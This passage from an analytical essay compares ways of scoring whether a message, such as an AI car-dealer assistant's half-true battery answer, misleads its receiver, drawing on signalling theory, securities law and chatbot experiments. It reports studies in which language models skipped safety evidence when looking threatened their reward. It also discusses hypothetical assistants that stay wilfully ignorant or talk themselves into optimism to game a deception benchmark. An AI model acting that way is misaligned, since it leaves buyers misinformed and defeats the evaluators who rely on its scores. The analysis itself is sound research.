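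The last term is the deception cost, with weight *e*, which takes the sender's own expectation as the target. The middle term is the lying cost, with weight *ℓ*, which penalizes departures from the literally true report, *s* + *x*. The noise *x* is included because language is imperfect. On a résumé, *s* might be what a candidate can do and *s* + *x* what her grades and degrees show. A candidate whose grades understate her ability has to depart from them to give the right impression.

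Raising the lying cost reduces exaggeration but also makes reports less informative, because the sender sticks to the literal language and passes its noise on to the receiver. Raising the deception cost has the opposite effects. The sender filters out more of the noise, so its reports carry more information. Receivers then respond more strongly to what it says, which gives it a greater incentive to exaggerate. They expect the exaggeration and discount it, so it misleads nobody on average. Setting the variances of the state, the signal's error and the language noise all to 1, with noise that averages zero, gives these values from Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas:

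| Lying cost (*ℓ*) | Deception cost (*e*) | Average exaggeration | Average squared gap between receiver's and sender's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

In the last row, a strict rule about words almost eliminates exaggeration but undoes most of the deception penalty's improvement to the receiver's beliefs.

The link between expected error and distance also holds in this model. In every row, the receiver's expected squared error is the gap in the final column plus 0.5. The 0.5 is the sender's own expected error, which comes from its noisy signal. Penalizing distance from the sender's belief therefore penalizes only the error that the sender could have prevented. The link holds because the receiver learns about the state only from the report. As before, it would not hold for a receiver with a cardiologist's expertise.

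Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the way to get nearly full information to the receiver at the lowest cost to the sender is to punish deception very heavily and tolerate some lying. The cost to the sender can fall almost to zero if the penalties are also linked, so that the penalty for an untrue report is larger when it also deceives. These results favour judging senders by the beliefs they induce rather than by their words. But the analysis assumes that whoever sets the penalty can observe the sender's expectation, and that the sender gets its signal for free. Since receivers see through the exaggeration, the sender gains nothing from it on average but still pays the penalties. A sender that could publicly decline to see the signal would have nothing to report and would avoid them.

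### Staying ignorant and convincing oneself

The most serious objection to this benchmark starts from that incentive. Suppose another car's file contains bad results that, read properly, support a credence of 0.2. If a dealer's assistant reads the file and still raises the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.7, its answer scores +0.16. If it never opens the file and relies on how long such batteries usually last, its own credence might be 0.7, and the same answer scores −0.04. The buyer is no better off, but the benchmark now counts the answer as helpful instead of misleading.

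Ignorance keeps a sender from being scored as misleading only if its default belief is already close to what it wants the receiver to believe. An assistant that knows nothing about the battery, has a credence of 0.5 that it will last, and persuades the buyer that it certainly will scores +0.25. Measuring from the sender's credence would therefore count as misleading the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues gave no information about a product, if their credence was middling when they asserted that it had the feature.

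People do avoid inconvenient knowledge. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, cites experiments in which participants who divided money used uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while appearing fair. Tafveez then tested four language models for similar behaviour. Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could first inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When the scenario offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

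A further experiment on 50 scenarios tested different reasons for not looking at evidence. When looking carried no penalty and created no obligations, all four models always looked. A 60-point penalty for looking cut the rate to 72% for Opus and to between 18% and 33% for the others. In another condition, looking carried no penalty, but the models had to fix whatever the evidence revealed, and the project might be delayed or cancelled. GPT-5.5 and Opus still always looked, but Sonnet looked 90% of the time and o3 only 40%. With the same duty but no risk of cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time. The models avoided evidence mainly when looking lost them points or, in o3's case, when it threatened the reward, and much less because knowing would oblige them to act.

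None of the models' stated reasons for skipping the check amounted to strategic ignorance, but this is weak reassurance. Tafveez also found that their explanations often cited the probability of a problem, which had little influence on what they did. His models were choosing whether to deploy something, not what to tell a customer. But training a sales assistant with its own credence as the benchmark would create the conditions that discouraged o3 from checking, because a bad result in the file would lead to a penalty for the profitable answer.

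A sender can also read the file and then persuade itself to stop believing what it learned. Sobel's framework can cover this case by treating a later version of the sender as the receiver. It is unclear whether language models do this on purpose, but their stated beliefs change easily. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts, while GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after researching the topics.

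These were mostly questions of value or policy, and a model that gives a new answer after a debate may only be staying consistent with the conversation. But when Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose actions instead of stating a position, 40.6% of its choices also changed after the debates. A dealer's assistant that spends an hour defending a car could plausibly end with a higher opinion of the battery than it started with. If its credence rose from 0.2 to 0.7, its final assurance to the buyer scores +0.16 by the earlier credence and −0.04 by the later one.

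Always using the earlier credence would not solve the problem, because senders also learn things during a conversation. Suppose an assistant starts at 0.7, opens the file, drops to 0.2 and candidly brings the buyer to 0.2 as well. Measuring from its initial belief gives +0.21, which counts the message as misleading even though it was the best thing the assistant could have done. The benchmark should be the credence that the same model would have after seeing the same evidence without having argued for the sale.

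Wilful ignorance is easier to deal with, because the sender's own beliefs can count against the decision not to look. Suppose the assistant that is at 0.7 and has not opened the file thinks that good results would take it to 0.9 and bad ones to 0.2. To be consistent with its present credence, it must give good results a probability of 5/7. If it leaves the file closed and conveys 0.7, it should expect the buyer's error to be 0.21. If it reads the file and candidly reports its new credence, it should expect 5/7 × 0.09 + 2/7 × 0.16, or 0.11. By its own estimate, not looking adds 0.10 to the buyer's expected error, nearly as much as the original battery answer did. The calculation depends on the assistant expecting that it might learn something. If it has convinced itself that the battery is sound and that any bad result would be a testing error, it expects to learn nothing from the file, and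 its own beliefs give no grounds for faulting it for not looking.

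## What all the evidence supports as the benchmark

An assistant still has a file even if it has convinced itself that the file contains nothing of interest. If we judge its answer by the credence the file supports, which was 0.2 in the dealer's case, the score is +0.16 whether the assistant read the file, left it closed or talked itself into optimism.

This benchmark is the full-information posterior, the credence that sound reasoning from all the relevant available evidence would give. It differs from the truth because good evidence can support a false conclusion. The first car's file supports 0.8, so about one in five batteries with such a file will fail, and an assistant that conveyed 0.8 to a buyer whose battery later failed did not mislead them. The benchmark also differs from the sender's credence because a sender can reason badly from good evidence, as the assistant did with this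 file.

### Whose evidence counts

The definition leaves open to whom the evidence must be available. Suppose batteries of this age are as likely as not to last three more years, and the file multiplies those odds by four, which gives 0.8. The buyer knows that the car will stand outdoors all winter, but not that this halves the odds. A minute's search would also turn up a recall notice that divides the odds by six. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the battery answer, which took the buyer from 0.5 to 0.7, scores as follows:

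| Evidence that counts | Posterior | Score against the prior |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender holds (the file) | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| What sender and receiver hold together (the file and the parking) | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| What the sender holds or could readily have found (the file and the recall) | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| Everything publicly available (the recall, but not the file) | 0.14 | +0.18 |

Counting only the evidence the sender has is easiest to check, but it gives the sender a reason not to search for more. Including what the receiver knows makes sense when the sender could have asked, and here one question about parking would have been enough. How much searching to expect depends on the stakes. For example, a sender giving advice about a drug dose should spend more than a minute searching.

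Public evidence is the natural choice for claims about health or science. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, defines misinformation as content that contradicts "the best available evidence". But if public evidence is the only benchmark, a sender with private bad news can mislead people without the score showing it. Suppose published studies support a credence of 0.8 that a drug is safe, and the maker's unpublished trial lowers it to 0.3. If the maker raises a doctor's credence from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is −0.09 measured against the public evidence and +0.21 measured against all the evidence the maker has.

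### Luck and carelessness

The best argument for this benchmark is that it keeps luck out of the score, as the sender's credence does, but still counts carelessness. The assistant that honestly misreads every cold-morning test looked helpful by its own credence, but it scores +0.16 by the file's 0.8. Measuring from the truth gives the same figure only as an average over many sales, while measuring from the file gives it at the first sale.

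One drawback is that two faults can cancel out. Let *q* be the receiver's credence, *s* the sender's and *F* the full-information posterior. Then

(*q* − *F*)² = (*q* − *s*)² + (*s* − *F*)² + 2(*q* − *s*)(*s* − *F*)

For the battery answer, this is 0.01 = 0.16 + 0.25 − 0.40. The buyer ended up close to what the file supports because the assistant's slanted answer offset most of its misreading of the file. A developer who saw only the 0.01 would miss both faults. The first two terms on the right are worth reporting separately, because the 0.16 measures how far the buyer ended up from the assistant's view and the 0.25 measures how badly the assistant read the file.

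### Sincere opinions in securities law

American judges have applied a standard much like this one, stated most fully in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued too, but they did not dispute that Omnicare sincerely believed its contracts were lawful.

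The Court rejected both of the simpler benchmarks, the truth and the speaker's sincerity. If a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, and a rival has just launched a sharper one, she is wrong but has not misstated a fact. A sincere opinion can still mislead, because investors expect that it follows some inquiry and "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". For example, "We believe our conduct is lawful" can mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it never consulted a lawyer. The relevant evidence is therefore what the speaker had and what a normal inquiry would have found. Under this part of the law, the funds did not have to prove any intent to deceive.

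A company need not mention every doubt. In one of the U.S. Supreme Court's examples, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts does not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Measuring squared error against the belief that all the lawyers' views support leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the company's statement raises an investor's confidence that the practice is legal from 0.5 to 0.9. If the seven views together support 0.85, the statement reduces the investor's squared error by 0.12. If all the lawyers had instead advised against the practice and their advice supported 0.3, the statement would increase the error by 0.32.

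The legal test still differs from a measure of beliefs, because what a particular investor came to believe does not decide the outcome. Judges ask what a reasonable investor would infer about the basis for an opinion after reading the whole document, including its hedges, and then compare that inference with the actual basis.

Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the reasoning, asked whose idea of a reasonable basis should count. He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough. On his view, a lawyer who does too little work but honestly thinks it is enough may be liable for malpractice, but not for misrepresentation. The majority answered that a company knows things about its own business that investors cannot, and that the statute does not require intent.

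Scalia's distinction matches the first two terms of the equation above. Malpractice is a large gap between the expert's credence and what the evidence supports, and misrepresentation is a gap between the client's credence and the expert's. His argument is a good reason to distinguish the two gaps but a weak reason to ignore the first, because the buyer of a bad battery loses the same money whichever gap is responsible.

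### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a related standard for AI systems. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The system's reasons for making the statement do not matter, so nobody has to establish what it believed.

Evaluators would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known, including what came to light later. They would then judge whether it was negligent, using only what the system had or could easily have found at the time. If the developer should have given the system some information but didn't, the developer is plausibly as responsible as if the system had known it. A falsehood is not negligent if the system had good reason to trust the source that misled it.

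Evans and colleagues also suggest using what comparable AI systems would say in the same situation as a practical stand-in for sound reasoning. For example, a sales system might claim that the hats it sells block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in that trade would have said something more accurate or said that they did not know. Judging each system by its own ability instead would reward companies for deploying systems that are weak or merely seem weak.

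This comparison fails if no similar systems exist, or if all of them have the same incentive to exaggerate. For such cases, Evans and colleagues suggest training a set of reference systems to predict the accuracy scores that evaluators would give. A statement is then negligent if both the evaluators and the reference systems score it below some threshold, so the standard rises as the reference systems improve. There is an exception for probabilities that fall between the evaluators' and the reference systems'. If the evaluators give 0.9 and the reference systems give 0.6, a system that gave 0.7 did better than the reference systems and is not negligent.

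The battery answer would pass this test because every sentence in it is true. Evans and colleagues' remedy is to let users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. That amounts to asking how far the user's belief is from the full-information posterior. Suppose the dealer's assistant has a file that supports a probability of 0.2, and the buyer's probability is 0.7. If the assistant tells the buyer that research would change little, it has stated a negligent falsehood, even if its first answer contained none.

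Courts have started to apply negligence to chatbots, but they look at the company's conduct more than at the chatbot's statement. American defamation law now generally requires at least negligence about a statement's falsity (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about a fabricated allegation that ChatGPT gave a journalist about a man named Walters. The court reasoned that Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and that releasing a system known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). It also accepted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Fault was only one of three independent grounds for the ruling (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells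 us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). A company could pass this test with careful procedures even if its product sometimes contradicts a document it was given. Under Evans and colleagues' standard, such a statement would be negligent if comparable systems would have got it right.

The law offers less guidance outside defamation. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes a long line of American cases that rejected claims over careless errors in publications, partly because publishers owe strangers no general duty of accuracy. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call confident output with subtle errors "careless speech" and examine whether the law could require providers to prevent it.

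### Knowing how the sender picks its messages

A related benchmark needs only the message and the sender's habits. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, starts from receivers who know how senders behave on average but not how this particular sender behaves. Sender G "misuses" a message M in the true state S if

Pr(S | M from G) > Pr(S | M from the population)

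and if, for at least one false state S′,

Pr(S′ | M from the population) > Pr(S′ | M from G)

A receiver who knew this sender's habits would give the true state a higher probability and some false state a lower one. The second condition follows from the first because the probabilities add up to 1. To count as deception, the misuse must also benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

Suppose the battery buyer raised their probability that the battery will last to 0.7 because most assistants that report a good overnight charge would also have mentioned a failed start. This assistant never mentions bad results, and a buyer who knew that would have stopped at 0.55. The assistant has misused the message if the battery fails, because the informed buyer would have given failure a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.30, but not if the battery lasts. In the report's formula, McWhirter's target is the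 truth, and his comparison point is what the receiver would believe if it knew the sender's habits. The message scores +0.19 if the battery fails and −0.11 if it lasts.

Fallis and Lewis object with a case in which misuse leaves the receiver better informed. There are three equally likely states. When a typical sender sends M, the receiver's probabilities become 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. One unusual sender sends M in the first two states and never in the third, so a receiver who knew this would assign 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the first state is the true one, this sender has misused M, because the receiver gives that state 2/5 instead of 1/2. Yet the receiver's probability for the true state rose from 1/3 to 2/5, which is an improvement on every accuracy measure that formal epistemologists have proposed. The sum of squared errors over the three states is 0.67 before the message, 0.56 after it and 0.50 for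 a receiver who knew the sender. The case is a serious problem for a definition of deception, but a measure can report both the gain over the receiver's prior beliefs and the shortfall from those of a receiver who knew the sender.

For AI systems, the greater difficulty is that a sender misuses a message only by departing from the average use. McWhirter holds that nobody misuses a message if everyone uses it in the same way, because receivers have learned how senders use it (quoted in Artiga and Paternotte 2017, *Deception*). Fallis and Lewis describe such a population in which a message still lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9. If one model answers most people's questions about cars, its own usage is close to the average, so it could leave out bad results in every conversation without misusing any message. It could also say the same thing about every battery, and a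 buyer who knew this would learn nothing and stay at 0.5, although the file supports 0.8.

### Who judges, and how much an answer can carry

To use all the evidence as the benchmark, someone has to decide what evidence was available and what follows from it, and sensible people disagree about both. Someone who thinks only one in five batteries of this age will last would read the same file and put the probability at 0.5 instead of 0.8. With 0.5 as the benchmark, the battery answer scores +0.04 instead of −0.08.

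Evaluators often do not need an exact figure, though. The battery answer's score against the prior changes sign at 0.6, so judges who estimate 0.65 and 0.95 agree that the answer helped. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.6, they can report that the evidence does not settle the matter. On contested questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise only overconfidence. They would treat a flat claim that a high minimum wage eliminates no jobs as negligent, but would accept a hedged claim that mentions the disagreement. An AI could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the evaluators, and recommend keeping many verdicts provisional and publishing the reasons for at least some of them.

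The U.S. Supreme Court requires investors to identify a particular fact that a company left out. A general complaint that the company lacked reasonable grounds is not enough. An auditor of AI systems could follow the same rule by naming the missing evidence, showing where the system could have found it, and estimating how much it would have changed a careful reader's beliefs.

A short answer can meet this benchmark without forty pages of test results, because the target is a credence, and "probably, about four chances in five" conveys the file's 0.8. A vaguer answer that takes the buyer only from 0.5 to 0.6 still scores −0.05, so incompleteness alone does not make an answer misleading. Similarly, the Court's rule does not impose a general duty to disclose, and a company can protect itself by giving the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. Scalia doubted that more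 hedging would help, since "in my estimation" already signals doubt. A single number is too little, however, for a receiver who has evidence of their own to add, such as a buyer who parks outdoors and needs to know that cold winters matter.

The hardest problem arises when the judge understands less than the AI. Suppose an AI soundly concludes from a scan that a patient has a 0.95 chance of being healthy, while the best available panel of doctors can justify only 0.6. If the AI moves the patient's belief from 0.5 to 0.95, its score for misleading is +0.11 by the panel's figure. Had it conveyed 0.6, the score would have been −0.01. Training the AI to lower this score would teach it to repeat the panel's opinion. If the panel instead accepts whatever it cannot check, the AI can make any uncheckable claim without penalty. Evans and colleagues anticipated this dilemma in 2021, when groups of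 human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, which is no longer true in many fields.

A weaker judge does have some advantages, since it can spend more time on a single statement and use evidence that emerged later. Evans and colleagues suggest investigating a few cases exhaustively and using cheaper methods to predict what such investigations would find in the rest. For cases where even an exhaustive investigation falls short, they propose having trusted AI systems judge untrusted ones, or certifying how a system was trained instead of checking what it says. Both options require a way to train systems that stay truthful on questions no human can check. The simplest way might be to train a system on questions people can check, but Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether the system would also be truthful about the rest.

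## The receiver's earlier beliefs as the point of comparison

The truth, the sender's credence and the full-information posterior are all targets. The obvious comparison point is what the receiver believed before the message, because misleading someone means leaving them with worse beliefs than they had. A traveller who asks the way to the station and hears only that it is north of the river could have learned more, but is no further from finding it than before.

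The prior is also easier to measure, because the receiver actually held it. Researchers can ask people what they think before a conversation and again afterwards. Any other comparison point is a belief the receiver would have held if something else had happened, so researchers have to estimate it.

### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms built his definition of misleading on the prior. In a passage from his 2010 book *Signals* that Fallis and Lewis quote, a signal misleads if it "moves the probability of a state in the wrong direction". It can do this by lowering the probability of the true state or by raising the probability of a false one. As Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, explains, Skyrms measures the information that a signal *M* carries in favour of a state *S* as

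log₂ Pr(*S* | *M*) − log₂ Pr(*S*)

The battery answer carries +0.49 bits in favour of the battery lasting and −0.74 bits in favour of it failing. If the battery does fail, both numbers have the wrong sign. With only two states, either half of the definition would be enough, because when one probability rises, the other must fall. With three or more states, a message can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other.

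Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary species whose females are equally likely to be land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic. A male does best by mating with a land female on dry land and with an amphibious one in the water, but both kinds of female do better on the beach. If these two kinds send the same signal and aquatic females send another, a male who receives the shared signal changes his probabilities for the three types from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and chooses the beach. Either kind of female then gets a payoff of 10, instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, the shared signal is misleading because it raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms used a variant of this game, in which every signal has that effect, to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception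 is impossible.

Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn over the third, which is empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did, but nobody has misled you, because you have learned one place where the ball is not. Ruling out a false state always leaves more probability for the remaining states, including the false ones. Fallis had already objected in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that Skyrms's signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been.

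The definition also gives odd results when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose the first state is true, and one piece of evidence moves someone from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Skyrms's definition counts this as misleading because the second state has become more probable. A further piece of evidence moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which also counts as misleading because the third state has risen from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet the two steps together raise the probability of the true state and lower both of the others. Undoing the first step would also count as misleading. Squared error, summed over the three states, avoids these problems. It falls from 0.67 to 0.56 and then to 0.38, and the total change is always the sum of the changes at each step.

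### Less accurate than before

Fallis and Lewis repair the definition by asking only whether the receiver's probabilities become less accurate overall. By this test, the shared signal in the mating game no longer counts as misleading, but at least one other signal in the game still does.

Suppose 7/9 of land females send a first signal and 2/9 send a second, while amphibious females do the reverse. A male who receives the first signal then assigns probabilities (7/9, 2/9, 0) to land, amphibious and aquatic. If the female is amphibious, he has correctly ruled out the aquatic type, but his probability for the true state has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis show that the loss outweighs the gain by using an intermediate belief state, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This state is no more accurate than the prior, since it gives the true state the same 1/3 and puts the rest on one false state. The male's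 final beliefs are clearly worse than the intermediate state, because they move probability from the true state to a false one. The squared errors are 0.67 for the prior, 0.89 for the intermediate state and 1.21 for the final beliefs, so the signal scores +0.54.

This male knows how females signal and updates his beliefs correctly, and the first signal helps him on average. When he receives it, the female lives on land seven times out of nine, and in those cases the signal scores −0.57. Its average score, including the other two cases, is −0.32.

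That result is general. As *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* puts it, someone who follows Bayes' rule has an expected posterior equal to their prior. Take a single claim and a receiver whose credences match the actual frequencies. The expected squared error is *c*(1 − *c*) before the message and the average of *q*(1 − *q*) after it. Since the average of *q* is *c*, the difference is

average score = −Var(*q*)

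which is never positive. If an assistant's answers leave its users further from the truth on average, the users must therefore be wrong about something, such as how common bad batteries are or how the assistant chooses what to mention. The same result exposes a weakness of the prior. An assistant that hides every bad result from users who know that it does so will never score as misleading on average, however little they learn from it.

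The repaired definition still depends on how one measures accuracy. A reader's comment below Davis's *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a forum post about signalling games, describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest want to hinder the search. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker, who knows the proportions, now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks south, directly away from the object. The probability the seeker gives to the true state has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic rule the seeker is better informed. But the squared error has also risen, from 0.75 to 0.89, so by that measure the witness misled them.

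Squared error gives the more sensible result here, but neither rule measures what the seeker loses by walking south. Martínez notes that both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's leave out payoffs. He also shows that a misleading signal can be part of a fair bargain, so a receiver who is misled on one occasion isn't necessarily being exploited. In the mating game, he describes a compromise halfway between the females' best outcome and the males'. One way to carry it out includes a signal that moves a male's beliefs to (0.7, 0.3, 0) when the second state is true. Those beliefs are less accurate than the prior by both squared error and the logarithmic rule.

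### The fireflies

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms offers this as a clear case of deception, and most people would agree.

Davis gives a fictional version with numbers. A patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. When the first predator copies the signal, males still treat a flash as proof of a mate, so their probabilities for mate, predator and nothing become (1, 0, 0). If a predator is there, their squared error rises from 1.06 to 2. Over many generations, however, males may come to respond to flashes according to how often mates and predators actually produce them. A flash then changes their probabilities to (2/3, 1/3, 0). A mate is still twice as likely as a predator, because the flash has only ruled out an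 empty patch, much as turning over the third cup ruled out one hiding place. Even if a predator is there, the males' error falls from 1.06 to 0.89.

Fallis and Lewis accept that, under their definition, the mimicry misled males when it was new but neither misleads nor deceives them at equilibrium, although they grant that it is sneaky. At equilibrium, a male that the predator eats still has more accurate beliefs after seeing the flash than he had before.

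Scoring each claim separately shows where the discomfort comes from. With a predator present, the flash scores −0.25 on whether the patch is empty and −0.25 on whether it holds a predator, but +0.33 on whether it holds a mate. Another comment on Davis's post makes this point without the figures and adds that the predator exploits the male's rising hope of a mate. An auditor who scored only the claim on which the receiver acts would call the flash misleading, but would also have to call turning over a cup in the shell game misleading. If the ball is under the second cup, turning over the third raises the probability that it is under the first from 1/3 to 1/2, which scores +0.14 on that claim alone.

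The firefly differs from the street performer in why the signal gets sent. To Davis, whether we call the flash deceptive matters less than the facts that predators flash because it draws in males that would do better to stay away, and that this works only because real mates use the same signal. He takes the second point from *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019), which distinguishes the information in a signal from its meaning. The information in the flash is "mate or hungry predator", which cannot be false when a predator sends it. Its meaning comes from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing, so it means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", which is false when a predator sends it. Similarly, a boy who keeps shouting "wolf" when there is none does not change the word's meaning to "wolf or bored boy".

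Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they offer their own account of what signals mean, under which the mimic's signal does mislead and deceive the male. Getting this case right is important because *Deception as mimicry* treats deception in general as a kind of mimicry.

Under Skyrms and Barrett's rule, the battery answer plausibly means "there is nothing bad in the file", because an assistant with exactly the buyer's goals would have reported any bad results. That meaning is false, although every sentence in the answer is true. But reaching this verdict requires working out how a cooperative sender would have answered, and the buyer's prior doesn't help with that.

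### Before the message, after silence, or from another source

People who compare a message with what the receiver "would otherwise have believed" may have different alternatives in mind. The battery buyer started at 0.5. If the assistant had declined to answer, the buyer might have suspected bad news and dropped to 0.35. And if there had been no assistant, the buyer might have paid an independent mechanic, who would have read the file properly and said 0.8. The battery answer, which took the buyer to 0.7, then scores as follows:

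| Target | Before the message (0.5) | After silence (0.35) | After asking the mechanic (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the battery lasts (1) | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Truth, if the battery fails (0) | +0.24 | +0.37 | −0.15 |
| Sender's credence (0.3) | +0.12 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
| Full-information posterior (0.8) | −0.08 | −0.19 | +0.01 |

Asking the mechanic reverses the sign in every row. Judged against what the file supports, the answer helped a buyer who would otherwise have been refused one, and slightly harmed a buyer who would otherwise have hired an expert.

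Receivers draw conclusions from silence, so it can move their beliefs away from the prior in either direction. A buyer who expects the assistant to volunteer any known fault may take its silence as reassurance and rise from 0.5 to 0.65. If the battery fails, the silence scores +0.17 against the prior. With silence as the comparison point, it scores zero by construction, and the battery answer scores only +0.07, because silence alone would have caused most of the increase in error.

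In the firefly game, Skyrms and Barrett treat darkness as one of the two signals. If mates and predators always flash, a male who sees no flash should conclude that the patch is empty. A predator that stayed dark would therefore leave him with a squared error of 2, and its flash scores −1.11 against that baseline. By this measure the flash is very informative, even though the male would have survived if the predator had stayed dark.

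### Silence in securities law

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether silence can mislead investors. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, effective in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued for fraud, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat from the limit.

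The fraud rule forbids false statements and the omission of facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he tells them nothing.

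Moab and the federal government had argued that investors know companies must report such threats, so a report that mentions none misleads them. The Court did not dispute that investors might reason this way, but it rejected the argument because the rule requires a statement, and because otherwise every missing mandatory fact would become a half-truth. A measure of beliefs doesn't need that limit. Suppose an investor thinks the probability that the storage business faces no serious threat is 0.5, then raises it to 0.8 after reading a report that mentions none. If the threat is real, the report scores +0.39 against the prior, whether or not any sentence in it was misleading.

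The Court's distinction mainly concerns who can sue and for what. Regulators can still punish a company for leaving out required facts, and investors can sue under another statute if the facts are missing from the registration statement for a share offering. The Court also declined to say what counts as a statement or when a half-truth misleads. An AI assistant that has answered a direct question can seldom rely on the distinction, because it has said something, as the child who mentioned dessert did, and the battery answer is a half-truth.

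### What the receiver would have learned elsewhere

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested whether it matters if people research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. They asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a check, since ratings can change just because people answer twice.

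Researching the statements raised belief in the true ones and lowered belief in the false ones. On the scale of the statistical model, the effect was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. So people's beliefs were more accurate after using the chatbots than before, but there was no detectable difference in accuracy between chatbots and a search engine. Chatbot users did finish about two minutes sooner.

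Luettgau and colleagues go further and treat the two methods as practically equivalent, which their data do not establish. They had decided in advance to regard any effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends beyond that range on both sides, and its upper end is half the size of the effect of doing research. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team worked, says in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that chatbots left people better informed, not worse. The data support that summary well if the comparison is with what people believed beforehand.

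In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help, and asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google. A critic and a defender of chatbots could therefore both cite the experiment accurately, each using a different control group.

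If a chatbot is compared with another source, such as web search, its score depends on how accurate that source is, which can change. If the web is full of errors on some topic, a chatbot that repeats half of them scores as helpful. Luettgau and colleagues also note that most search engines now display AI-written summaries, which their search group did not have. Repeating the experiment now could mean comparing one language model with another, and the score would not reflect errors that both shared.

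Such experiments also do not show what effect one particular answer had. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, not the effect of what was said in it, because people help to shape their own conversations. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot may have very different conversations. An experiment can show that people given a chatbot end up about as well informed, on average, as people given a search engine, even if some of them received answers that left them much worse informed than a search would have.

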